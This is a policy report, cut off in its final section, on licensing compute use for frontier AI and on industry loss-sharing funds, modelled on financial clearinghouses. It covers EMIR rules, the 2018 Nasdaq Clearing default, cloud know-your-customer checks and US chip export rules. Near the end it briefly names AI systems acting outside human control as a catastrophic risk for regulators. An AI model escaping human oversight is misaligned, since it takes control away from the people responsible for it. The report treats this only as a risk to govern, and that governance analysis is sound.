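# Entry gates and loss-sharing funds for frontier AI: who may use large-scale compute, and who pays for incidents

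## What is proposed, and how clearinghouses in finance already do it

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Training these models takes large amounts of compute, the computing power of specialised chips, which fill large data centres. Campaigners, lawyers, insurers and some of the developers have proposed that a company should have to meet conditions before it may use compute on that scale, or before it may release the resulting model. Any such condition is an entry gate. There are also proposals that a developer should be able to pay for the harm its models cause, and that the other developers should cover whatever it cannot pay.

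These ideas have three parts, which come from separate literatures: an entry test, proof of ability to pay, and a fund through which developers share losses. Clearinghouses in finance already combine all three. A clearinghouse guarantees trades between its members and shares out the loss when a member cannot pay.

### The parts and their terms

An entry test needs a rule for who must take it. Many proposals use a compute threshold, a number of training operations above which the rule applies. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) identifies the threshold in President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as the first to take effect. President Trump revoked the order on taking office. The European Union included a threshold in its AI Act in June 2024. California's legislature passed a bill with one, Senate Bill 1047, but the governor vetoed it. Thresholds can also be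 based on revenue or spending. In June 2026 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, published a framework that would cover a developer of very large models only if its yearly AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research spending exceeded $1 billion, according to the law firm Baker Botts in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

Someone also has to run the test. Under a know-your-customer rule, the company that sells the compute does part of this, because it must identify its customers and check what they intend to do. A government agency or a self-regulatory organisation could also do the testing. A self-regulatory organisation is an industry body that writes and enforces rules for its members, usually under a government agency. The standard American example is Finra, which regulates stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to an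 article in Lawfare, the key features of such bodies are mandatory membership, industry funding and a supervising agency that can veto what they do.

Proof of ability to pay addresses a different problem, which is that a developer can cause more damage than it can pay for. A developer that owns $5 billion and causes $50 billion of damage can lose only the $5 billion, whatever a court awards. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Because it cannot pay the full damages, the prospect of them does not fully deter it. A capital requirement makes a company hold a minimum amount of its own money to absorb losses. Insurance covers losses with an insurer's money, and a catastrophe bond covers them with money from investors, who lose their stake if a specified disaster happens.

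A loss-sharing fund is money that several companies pay in advance, or owe after an incident, to cover harm caused by any one of them. Companies can pay in advance through a mutual insurer, which they own. Trout, Dattani and Kvist, in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, trace American mutual insurance to the fire insurer that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which also pushed its members to build with brick. Under residual liability, companies pay nothing until an incident happens, and then the others must pay the damages that the responsible company cannot. A government backstop is a public promise to cover losses above what private funds can pay. All of these arrangements create moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss, and there is some evidence of it in clearing.

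### Which proposals contain which parts

Entry tests have the most prominent backers. The campaign group ControlAI wants an American regulator to issue three tiers of licence above compute thresholds, beginning with a licence to train any model that takes more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) operations. ControlAI's British version of the plan has a separate licence for compute itself. Applicants for the British training licence would have to present detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a system that proved too dangerous.

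Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that a standards body modelled on Finra should examine frontier models before release. At first, developers would voluntarily share a model up to 30 days ahead. Later, a model would have to pass the examination before its developer could deploy it in the United States. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* lists the chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI among those who welcomed the idea. Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models. The bill that Anthropic later drafted grants a narrower power, according to Baker Botts, because the Department of Commerce could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge. Hassabis's gate would apply at deployment, well after a developer has used the compute, and would exempt start-ups and academic systems.

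Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, would require developers to buy liability insurance, arguing that an insurer with its own capital at stake will judge risk more honestly than an auditor the developer picks. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) argues for catastrophe bonds to cover the extreme losses that ordinary insurers will not take on. Both are ways for developers to prove they can pay.

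*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) goes on to sketch a hypothetical loss-sharing scheme for catastrophic frontier risk, with several layers of cover. Frontier companies would insure one another through a non-profit mutual, and catastrophe bonds would raise money from the capital markets. If a disaster would still bankrupt the company responsible, the rest of the industry would be liable for the remainder. This is the fullest account of who would pay, and it has two of the three parts. The mutual would emphasize technical loss control, which could in time work like an entry test if membership became compulsory and the mutual could turn applicants away.

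The closest proposal to all three is in a Common Dreams opinion article, *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, which asks Congress to forbid frontier developers to sell shares to the public until they hold a federal licence. The licence would require independent evaluation before deployment, an authority that could pause training regardless of the developer's supply contracts, and "insurance and compensation funds scaled to plausible harms". Developers whose shares already trade, such as Alphabet and Meta, would need the licence for their frontier work. The proposal therefore restricts share offerings and frontier work, but sets no separate condition on access to compute. The article does not specify who would pay into the funds, in what proportion, who could draw on them or in what order. It is also unclear whether one developer's fund would cover another developer's accident.

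No published plan appears to combine the three parts and attach them to compute, and existing law is even further from doing so. Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's survey of American requirements, describes voluntary federal arrangements, several congressional bills that have not passed, and state laws. California requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will apply from January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028.

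### How a clearinghouse works

Suppose one company agrees to sell another electricity for delivery next year. If the price moves sharply, one of them will face a loss and may go bankrupt before it pays. A clearinghouse takes on this risk by buying from the seller and selling to the buyer, so each has a contract only with the clearinghouse. As long as every member pays, the clearinghouse collects from one side what it owes the other. If a member stops paying, the clearinghouse still owes the other side and has to replace or sell the defaulter's contracts at the current market price. The rest of its rules exist to make such defaults rare and to settle in advance who bears the cost.

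Article 37 of EMIR, the EU's clearing regulation, sets the conditions for joining a clearinghouse, which European law calls a central counterparty, or CCP. ESMA, the EU's securities markets authority, reprints the article in full in *Draft RTS on the elements to be considered when a CCP establishes* (2026), a report on more detailed admission standards. A clearinghouse must set objective, transparent and non-discriminatory criteria that ensure members have enough money and operational capacity to meet their obligations. It may restrict access only to control its own risk. If it refuses an applicant that meets the criteria, it must justify the refusal in writing, based on a comprehensive risk analysis. Companies from outside finance must also show how they would meet margin requirements and contributions to the loss-sharing fund, including in stressed markets.

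After admitting members, the clearinghouse must make sure they continue to meet the criteria, with a comprehensive review at least once a year. It must warn its regulator if a member's condition worsens enough to threaten a default. It also needs objective procedures for suspending members that no longer qualify and for managing their exit. The threat of expulsion makes these rules effective, because a trader without access to clearing cannot use the market that depends on it.

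Once admitted, a member posts margin, which is collateral against its own open contracts. The clearinghouse calculates the amount from market prices. When prices move against the member, the clearinghouse issues a margin call, a demand for more collateral, sometimes within the same day. A member that misses the call is in default, often before its losses exceed the collateral it has already posted.

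Margin covers a member's losses in ordinary conditions. The default fund, which all members pay into beforehand, covers losses in worse conditions. Under Article 42 in ESMA's online rulebook, each member's contribution must be proportional to its exposures, so a member that brings more risk pays more. The clearinghouse sets a minimum contribution and a minimum size for the fund. It also commits some of its own capital.

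If all this runs out, the clearinghouse may call on surviving members for more. Article 43 of EMIR (European Union, 2025) allows such calls but requires that members have limited exposures to the clearinghouse. ESMA (2014) considered whether the limit could be a fixed sum, a multiple of the member's existing contribution, or absent altogether, and referred back to the requirement of limited exposure. A member should be able to work out before it joins how much another member's failure could cost it.

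### One default, followed through

The default waterfall is the fixed order in which different sources of money absorb a loss. For example, a member might fail and leave a loss of 200 million, having posted 80 million in margin and paid 20 million into the default fund. The clearinghouse has committed 10 million of its own capital, and the surviving members have together contributed 60 million to the fund.

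| Source of money, in order of use | Pays (millions) | Loss still uncovered (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| The defaulter's margin | 80 | 120 |
| The defaulter's own contribution to the default fund | 20 | 100 |
| The clearinghouse's capital | 10 | 90 |
| The survivors' contributions to the default fund | 60 | 30 |
| A call on the survivors for new money | 30 | 0 |

The defaulter has paid 100 million, the clearinghouse 10 million and the survivors 90 million. A survivor that had supplied a tenth of the 60 million loses its 6 million and, if the call is split in the same proportions, owes another 3 million. The default fund is now empty, so the survivors also have to refill it. They keep their margin, because Article 45 of EMIR bars a clearinghouse from using the margin of members in good standing to cover another member's default.

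The defaulting member pays first because it took the risk. The clearinghouse pays next because it admitted that member and set its margin, and it has a motive to do both well because its own capital is used before the surviving members' contributions. The surviving members pay last because they had no part in the trades, though they have an interest in strict admission rules and adequate margin for everyone else.

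### How large the fund must be

European law fixes the minimum size of the default fund by imagining particular failures. Let E₁, E₂ and E₃ be the clearinghouse's exposures to the three members to which it is most exposed, from largest to smallest, under "extreme but plausible market conditions". Exposure here means what the clearinghouse would lose beyond the member's margin. The fund F must satisfy

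F ≥ max(E₁, E₂ + E₃).

With exposures of 100, 70 and 50 million, the second and third total 120 million, which is more than the largest alone, so the fund must hold at least 120 million. If the largest exposure were 150 million, the fund would have to hold at least 150 million. Article 43 also requires the fund F plus the clearinghouse's other resources R to be enough at all times to cover the failure of at least the two members with the largest exposures, so that F + R ≥ E₁ + E₂. In the first example, that sum is 170 million, so if the fund held only its minimum of 120 million, other resources would have to supply the remaining 50 million.

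Some clearinghouses hold more in the default fund than the law requires. ECC, a German clearinghouse, makes the fund large enough on its own to cover its two largest members and monitors members' exposures under stress every day, according to its *Default Fund and Supplementary Margin Methodology Procedure*.

The arithmetic is simple, but the E's are hard to estimate. A clearinghouse estimates them from scenarios that must include the most volatile periods its markets have experienced and possible future ones, and must allow for sudden sales and markets where buyers disappear. In the worked default above, the loss beyond margin was 120 million against a default fund of 80 million. Calls on surviving members exist to cover such shortfalls, whether the clearinghouse underestimated its exposure or the event was worse than anything it considered plausible.

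### The default at Nasdaq Clearing in 2018

On 10 September 2018 a Norwegian trader, Einar Aas, failed to pay a margin call at Nasdaq Clearing in Sweden. He had bet that Nordic and German electricity prices would converge. FIA, the futures industry's trade association, reports that the gap between them widened that day by 17 times the average move of earlier sessions. Nasdaq declared him in default the next morning and auctioned his portfolio among four other members. The winning bid left a loss of €114 million beyond what his collateral covered.

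The waterfall then largely followed the rules. Nasdaq contributed €7 million of its own capital, and the members' default fund covered the remaining €107 million, or 94% of the shortfall. This used up nearly two thirds of the €166 million fund. Solsvik and Karagiannopoulos reported in *Nasdaq's Nordic clearing buffer almost fully restored after power trader's default* that the firms on this 166-member market had until the end of Monday, 17 September, to replenish the fund or face default themselves. They had fully refilled it by that day. Aas lost his place on the exchange, according to Quartz's *On the anniversary of Lehman’s collapse, a stunning trader default in Norway*.

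This arrangement assigned the loss within days and the market kept running, but it controlled risk much less well because of how Nasdaq calculated the margin. *Two defaults at CCPs, 10 years apart* (2018), published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the central banks' own bank, examines the calculation. Nasdaq based its requirement on the largest two-day price moves of the past year, plus an extra allowance, but then gave Aas a 50% reduction on the assumption that Nordic and German prices would keep moving together, the same assumption his trade depended on. It also didn't charge him extra for holding a large share of a shrinking market, where a forced sale would be expensive. BIS found the reasons unclear, but noted that some observers suspect clearinghouses of setting margins with competition for business in mind.

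In January 2021, Sweden's financial supervisor fined Nasdaq Clearing 300 million kronor (about $36 million) over deficiencies that the default had exposed (Buli, 2021). The fine was several times larger than the clearinghouse's own €7 million share of the loss, which suggests that the capital it had at stake was too small on its own to keep it careful.

When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, ten years before Aas's much smaller failure, the London clearinghouse that held its interest rate swaps had to unwind 66,390 trades with a face value of $9 trillion. It used about a third of Lehman's margin and passed no loss to anyone else. Lehman's portfolio was relatively balanced and its market was deep, while Aas had one concentrated bet in a thin market. A member's size is therefore a rather poor guide to the loss it may leave behind.

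### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The firms that lost €107 million in 2018 were members of the market, and the money went to keep the clearinghouse's promises to members. Each had paid into the fund because it wanted that guarantee for its own trades. An AI developer that paid into a common fund would get no such guarantee. If a rival's model shut down a hospital network, the fund would pay the hospital and its patients, because they were the ones harmed. Developers would therefore have much less reason to set up a fund voluntarily, and a statute or a court would probably have to make them pay.

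Frontier AI companies may already have some reason to watch one another. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that they share a liability of sorts in their common reputation, because an AI accident on the scale of Three Mile Island, the American reactor accident of 1979, would hurt all of them. But a shared reputation doesn't determine how much each company should pay or to whom, and a company that expects its rivals to take the blame may see an accident elsewhere as an opportunity.

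Ordinary liability rules do not fill the gap by themselves. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaigning non-profit, has written a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, so victims would not have to prove a defect. All developers in an AI model's chain of development would be jointly and severally liable, so a victim could claim the whole sum from any one of them. The developers would then divide the cost according to how much each had contributed to the harm. The bill would reach only companies that helped to make the model, whereas a clearing member also pays for losses on trades it had nothing to do with. Among the AI proposals, only residual liability or a mutual would make companies pay for harm they had no part in.

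Because AI incidents can harm outsiders, a fund for AI would also need a procedure for judging claims, which a clearinghouse can largely do without. At Nasdaq, an auction put a single figure on the loss from Aas's default. An AI fund would face claims from people who never dealt with the developer, over injuries that may take years to appear, and there would be disputes about whether the model or its user was to blame.

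Pricing the risk is a second difficulty. A clearinghouse can value every member's contracts each day because a market quotes prices for them, and even so Nasdaq's estimate fell €114 million short. No market quotes a price for the risk that a given model will help someone build a weapon, and there is little history to use instead. Among the incidents that leading laboratories had disclosed, Baker Botts counted none with damage above $1 billion or widespread deaths, so the figures needed to apply the sizing rule are missing. A fund could still charge developers by revenue or training compute, which are easy to measure, but neither necessarily tracks the danger, as the contrast between Lehman and Aas suggests.

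The small number of frontier developers makes this worse. The rule for sizing a default fund assumes that most members can still pay after a failure. Nasdaq could divide its loss among 166 members. With six developers, a fund sized to survive the failure of the two most exposed would rely on the other four, and the same accident might well have hit them too, through a shared technique, a shared supplier or a collapse of public confidence in the industry.

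A margin call works because a losing position usually worsens gradually, and the clearinghouse can watch it happen. It can take more collateral while the member still has some, or else close the position. The harm from an AI model may come all at once, from a model that had looked safe the day before. A regulator could perhaps ask for more collateral after a near miss, or when tests found a dangerous capability. This would be the closest thing to a margin call, but someone would have to decide how many dollars to require for a given test result. Closing a position is even harder to replicate. Nasdaq could limit the loss by selling Aas's contracts to another trader, but a developer that has published its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, cannot recall the copies.

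Article 48 of EMIR requires a clearinghouse to close out a defaulter's positions without exposing other members to losses that they "cannot anticipate or control". A loss-sharing fund would expose AI developers to much the same kind of loss, unless they had a right to inspect one another's safety work or a body that did it for them. This is a strong reason to combine the fund with an entry test. It is also a reason to cap what each developer could owe, though victims or the government would then bear any losses above the cap. According to the Common Dreams article, insurance, capital requirements and compensation funds all assume that someone can pay for the harm afterwards, which is untrue of an existential catastrophe. Protection against harm of that kind would have to come from the entry test alone.

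### Clearing for transactions by AI agents

*RAILS* (de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan, 2026) applies the idea of clearing directly to AI, though to much smaller losses. It covers AI agents, which are programs that buy things, make bookings or write software on someone's behalf, and proposes a protocol for deciding whether an agent did what it had committed to do and, if not, who was at fault. In one example, a procurement agent decides that a $40,000 part meets a specification and releases the payment. Even if the payment is valid and the seller is honest, the buyer can still end up with the wrong part.

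The parties first sign a machine-readable contract that sets out the task, the criteria for success and the weakest kind of evidence they will accept. While the agent works, it and outside systems file evidence such as logs and receipts. Several verifiers, which may be programs or people, then judge the result independently, and each declares which evidence it relied on. The protocol grades that evidence, from the agent's own unverified report at the bottom to a cryptographic proof at the top. If a verifier relied on any item below the agreed minimum, its vote does not count. Otherwise the vote's weight depends on the verifier's past reliability. The weighted majority determines the verdict, which comes with a finding of fault and an estimate of the loss.

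The verdict leads to a financial instruction, which can include the forfeiture of collateral. The instruction stays provisional until the evidence and the level of confidence are sufficient, the verifiers have no unresolved conflict and the time for appeal has passed. The central guarantee is that no instruction with financial consequences rests on evidence below the agreed minimum. De Valois-Franklin and Bogdan acknowledge that this follows directly from their definitions, and it assumes that verifiers report honestly what they relied on. The guarantee concerns procedure, so a verdict can satisfy it and still be wrong.

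RAILS thus supplies one part of a clearinghouse for AI, a way to decide when a company forfeits its collateral. Separate systems, which it calls settlement-risk standards, would hold the collateral and pay claims, and a default fund would also have to come from outside. RAILS also relies on a signed contract between the parties. Most victims of a frontier accident would have signed nothing, so a fund for them would need another source for findings of fault, most likely the courts.

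## Checking customers at the compute provider

A developer that rents its compute has to order it months before there is a model to test, so the provider is the earliest point where an entry gate could apply. American banks must already identify their customers, find out who ultimately owns them and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed extending these duties to companies that rent out AI chips, an idea Microsoft had already backed. The rules now in force came later and adopt only part of the proposal.

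### A large order, step by step

Suppose a company asks a cloud provider for 10,000 AI chips for 120 days, and each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. The provider can calculate the most computation the customer could do:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 120 days × 86,400 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations.

That is just above 10²⁶, the threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order. The provider can work this out without looking at the customer's data, because it already counts chip-hours for billing. Egan and Heim proposed setting the first threshold at roughly the amount of computation used to train the leading models of 2023, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and reviewing it regularly.

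If a customer signs for the full 120 days, the provider checks the customer before the work starts. A customer that rents a week at a time is harder to identify in advance, so Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. In this example, the warnings would come on about day 58 and day 93, and the customer would cross the threshold on day 116. If the customer had not passed the check by then, the provider would cut off its access. Egan and Heim expect few such cases, because customers at this scale usually negotiate with a sales team in advance, and most customers use either far less compute than the threshold or far more.

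The provider first collects company documents and the names of directors and board members. It also identifies the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it, and checks all this against government registers. It then asks in general terms what the compute is for and whether the customer will rent it to others.

Next the provider compares the customer with high-risk profiles written by the government. Possible warning signs include appearing on a sanctions list, strong ties to a country of concern, and money of unclear origin. Another is an order for far more compute than today's leading models needed, which might be the first sign that someone is attempting something new. The provider reports any match to the government and records whether it granted or refused access.

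A match doesn't always lead to a refusal. The government could order a provider to pause or end service to a customer that broke the rules, and export law could forbid sales to listed companies. If safe-development practices became compulsory, the provider could also ask for confirmation that the customer followed them. The gate would therefore depend mostly on rules made elsewhere. Without them, the check would stop few customers other than those who could not or would not identify themselves.

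The banks' experience suggests that providers would need a reason to comply. Egan and Heim recount that American regulators did not enforce the banks' reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 caused reports to rise sharply, and more customers tried to avoid being reported. The checks have also become expensive, costing American financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Compute providers would have far fewer customers to check, so their costs should be much lower.

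### What a provider can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes four roles that providers could take on and assesses how far they could already perform each one.

| Role | What the provider does | How feasible it was in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models and data from theft | Good enough against opportunistic attackers, but not against expert ones such as state-backed hackers |
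| Record keeper | Keeps details of customers and the compute they use | Highly feasible, since providers already collect most of this |
| Verifier | Confirms who the customer is, what kind of work it is running and how much compute it uses | Likely feasible for very large jobs |
| Enforcer | Limits or cuts off service | Easy for a whole account, but not for a particular model unless the provider reads the customer's code or data |

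The verifier's job is the hardest to do without reading customer data. A provider can see how many chips a customer has, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and how much data passes between them. A large training run tends to use tens of thousands of chips steadily and exchange little data with the internet, so its measurements should differ from those of a finished model answering the public's questions. Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collect such measurements to improve their service.

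In one experiment that Heim and colleagues cite, software trained on measurements of this kind identified types of AI work with 95% accuracy. They doubt that it would do as well in a commercial data centre, because researchers in this field have mostly run the jobs themselves on a small range of equipment. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake led to a false report to a regulator. Heim and colleagues would therefore also ask customers to declare what they were running, and investigate when the measurements were unclear.

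This would give a regulator a fair idea of whether a customer was training a model and how much computation it had used. It would not reveal what data went into the model or whether the developer had run a particular safety test. A technique called confidential computing might eventually let a customer prove such facts without exposing anything else, but it needs more development.

### From notification to permission

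A government can learn from a customer check that a large training run is coming. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) describes how governments could move from knowing about such runs to deciding whether to allow them. The IAEA is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and the NPT is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts nuclear exports.

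Belfield would first require developers to notify the government before a training run above the threshold. Later, they would also have to submit a risk assessment covering the capabilities they expected, their security and their testing plans. Nuclear operators already make a similar written case that a plant is safe. In time, a regulator might have to approve each run before it began.

Security requirements would also become stricter, and auditors would receive anonymised reports on how the largest data centres were being used. Under one proposed method, an auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't solve it in time may be busy with an undeclared run, though the auditor learns only whether the chip is in use. In the last domestic step, the release gate, a regulator decides from independent tests whether the developer may deploy the model. Unlike many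 other plans, Belfield's makes access to compute conditional on good conduct, since a company that refused to take part could lose the right to build up a large stock of advanced chips.

Belfield would then apply the same condition to countries. A new International AI Agency would set standards and monitor compliance. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to countries whose regulation the agency had certified. Companies need each new generation of chips to stay competitive, so a country could not escape the condition for long by stockpiling. The agreement would need few founding members because the key suppliers are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

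This could take decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency did not settle its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, thirteen years after it was founded.

### What the law requires in late 2026

American law contains some of these checks, aimed mainly at China. The Commerce Department proposed a customer-identification rule in January 2024. According to Crowell & Moring's *Who IaaS Your Foreign Customer*, the rule would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and ensure that foreign resellers ran similar checks. Providers would also have had to report certain transactions involving large AI models that could be used for cyberattacks. An American developer renting from an American provider would not have faced the identity check.

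The proposal rested partly on Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, and partly on an order President Trump signed in January 2021, so the revocation removed only part of its legal basis. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted, based on a March 2025 copy of the document.

Export controls have gone further by linking some chip licences to customer checks. Since January 2026, sellers of some advanced chips to China can get case-by-case review of their licence applications instead of a likely refusal. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists these checks among the conditions, along with safeguards on remote access.

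A broader rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took effect on 19 November 2026. The bureau presented it as a way to stop companies avoiding limits on chip exports by renting the chips in third countries (BIS, 2026). Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know that the centre provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Customers with a parent company in one of those countries also count.

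According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter that wants to show it had no such knowledge is expected to obtain and keep records of the data centre's customer checks, including who owns those customers. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the exporter must resolve the problem before going ahead. The rule can also apply to chips already installed if the data centre later starts serving the restricted companies.

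The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure of how fast the chips can calculate. Egan and Heim's threshold is based on the total number of operations, so a customer would eventually reach it even with a small cluster. Under the November rule, a restricted company could keep a cluster below the limit indefinitely. That suits a rule meant to limit a rival country's access, but it gives little indication of whether any particular model is dangerous.

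Its legal basis is also uncertain. The bureau had previously advised that export law did not cover renting out computing capacity, and had supported a bill to change this, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It now says that supplying chips for this purpose has been banned since October 2023, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau explicit authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act To Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, 2026). The Senate had not passed it by mid-November, and in early December several lawmakers wanted to attach it and other chip proposals to the annual defence bill, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces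 new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

The same November rule formally ended the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government had already said it would not enforce. The repeal removed controls on exporting model weights and a scheme for approving data centres in advance, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The state laws in California, New York and Illinois described earlier put their duties on developers. The compute threshold in the EU's AI Act determines which models need closer scrutiny, not which customers a cloud provider must check.

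Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, has indicated that it won't sell to customers that rent out more than half of their chips to Chinese companies, according to Mint's *Nvidia flags legal risks for chip buyers*, which cites CNBC. A private supplier can therefore impose an entry gate without a statute, although this one also depends on the nationality of the companies renting the chips.

### Whether compute is a good sign of danger

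Belfield defends compute thresholds on practical grounds. Governments often learn what a model can do only after it has been trained, and by then someone could have stolen it. The amount of computation is known earlier, and more computation has generally meant more capability.

The connection weakens as developers find ways to get the same result from less compute. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations today would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, and a fixed threshold would miss it. Egan and Heim propose reviewing the threshold and lowering it if necessary. But a lower threshold would bring in smaller customers, and they expect the scheme to be cheap because it would apply only to a handful of customers who spend tens of millions of dollars on a model. Frontier training runs are also growing, so more developers cross any fixed threshold. An old threshold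 could therefore cover many harmless models and still miss some dangerous ones.

Developers also add capability after the initial training, by refining a model on smaller sets of data or rewarding it for good answers. This can take much less compute, and someone who starts with an openly released model can skip the initial training. Heim and colleagues would also measure the compute used to run finished models, which roughly indicates how widely and how fast a company is using them. This helps show how far harm might spread, but a provider still could not tell a dangerous model from a harmless one of the same size.

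Egan and Heim accept that some specialised models already raise concerns about chemical and biological weapons while using little compute. They would leave these models to other safeguards, because a threshold low enough to catch them would overwhelm regulators with reports. Belfield also says his plan would be much less compelling if more compute stopped producing better models, or if developers could spread training across many sites. A compute threshold is best used to decide whom a regulator should look at first, since models below it may still be dangerous.

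### Developers that own their data centres

A company that trains models in its own data centres has no outside provider to check it. Heim and colleagues point out that the most advanced AI research takes place at the largest data-centre companies or with their close partners, so this gap affects the developers the gate is meant for.

Egan and Heim respond by counting these companies as compute providers too, so that none could escape by calling its work internal. They also favour having the companies monitor and keep records of their own use, though they think this would probably need new legal authority. But a customer check adds little when a company such as Google is its own customer. The useful part would be the company's report to the government, which someone else would have to verify. Belfield's data-centre audits would do this better than a customer check.

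Partnerships cause a milder version of the same problem. Microsoft has worked closely with OpenAI, and Amazon and Google with Anthropic. Such a provider might have to report or cut off a company whose success it profits from. Weil's objection to auditors chosen by the developer applies here too, because a provider would be a more reliable gatekeeper if refusing a customer didn't hurt its own interests.

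### Splitting orders and going abroad

Customers may try to hide how much compute they use. Bank customers have long split large payments into smaller ones to avoid reports, and a developer could similarly divide its work or use shell companies. Egan and Heim propose that providers compare information about customers, with legal guidance so that cooperation between competitors does not break antitrust law, and that the government carry out spot checks. Large training runs are easier to spot than payments, because developers prefer to keep thousands of chips closely connected in one place.

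Moving to a provider in a country with looser rules is a more serious problem, and there is evidence that companies do it. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced AI chips after the United States restricted chip sales to China. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* attributes this mainly to new data centres that rented computing power to Chinese companies, along with some probable smuggling.

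Egan and Heim propose agreements with allies, backed if necessary by the threat of withholding American chips. The November 2026 rule shows that the United States is prepared to regulate its chips abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes new licence requirements for exports to those four countries and Brazil, with an exception for some buyers with American headquarters. Such controls give Washington leverage over foreign data centre operators who want American chips, but much less over a country that makes its own.

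Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would rely on the same leverage. He acknowledges that it would encourage smuggling and efforts to build rival chips, and that countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might resent having to earn access. He replies that export controls already create these incentives, and that certification would at least offer excluded countries a way in. This argument has become stronger for the Emirates, which also face a new licence requirement under the November rule. It is weaker for any country that can still buy chips freely, since the agreement would make it earn access it already has.

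### Insurance and capital

None of these plans has the provider check whether a customer could pay for harm. Egan and Heim's list of checks covers identity, ownership, purpose and the source of the customer's money, but not insurance or minimum capital. The four roles in *Governing Through the Cloud* don't include a check on ability to pay either, and Belfield leaves liability out of his plan. The November rule deals with who owns the customer.

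A financial condition would be fairly easy to add. Heim and colleagues suggest that a provider could withhold compute until a developer showed that it had a required licence or approval, and a provider could require a certificate of insurance in the same way. The provider would only have to confirm that the certificate was genuine. Someone else would have to decide how much cover was enough, because a cloud company knows far too little about its customers to judge. Providers already have reason to look into a large customer's finances, but only to make sure it can pay for the compute.

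## Membership bodies that test developers before deployment

A cloud provider can check whether a developer holds a licence, but someone else has to decide who should get one. Finra makes most of these decisions for American stockbrokers, and several proposals would create a similar body for AI. Other proposals leave the decision to a government agency, a judge or licensed private assessors.

### How membership becomes a licence

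Every brokerage firm that trades publicly listed shares, and every registered broker, must belong to Finra (Thomas 2026, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*). Companies that want to sell shares to the public, by contrast, can choose between stock exchanges with different rules. Finra has more than 3,000 member firms, and industry fees give it a budget of $1.3 billion, almost as large as that of its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

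Members must follow Finra's rules on customer protection, record-keeping, staff supervision, money laundering and much else. Finra writes these rules and the SEC approves them. Minor changes take effect immediately, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Complete rewrites first go through public comment, which often takes a few months. The SEC can also add to Finra's rules or delete parts of them.

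If Finra's examiners find that a firm has misused customers' money, Finra can fine the firm, order it to repay the customers, suspend it or expel it permanently. The firm can appeal within Finra, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. If it loses its appeal against expulsion, it has to stop trading, because there is no other body to join. Membership therefore works as a licence, even though a private organisation grants it.

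Finra's record is mixed. In 1994 the "odd-eighths" scandal, in which dealers avoided certain price quotes and so kept their margins wide, led the SEC to demand more public representation on governing boards. Bernard Madoff's fraud later went unnoticed among thousands of firms. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, which would be easier to watch but would each have far more political influence than a typical broker.

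### Two designs for an AI version

In April 2026 Thomas proposed that Congress require AI companies above a certain size to join the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that then included every major laboratory except xAI. Size would be measured by compute, revenue or research spending. The Forum would become the regulator, and each member would have a seat on its board alongside independent directors approved by a new federal agency. The rules would cover catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and AI systems that act outside human control.

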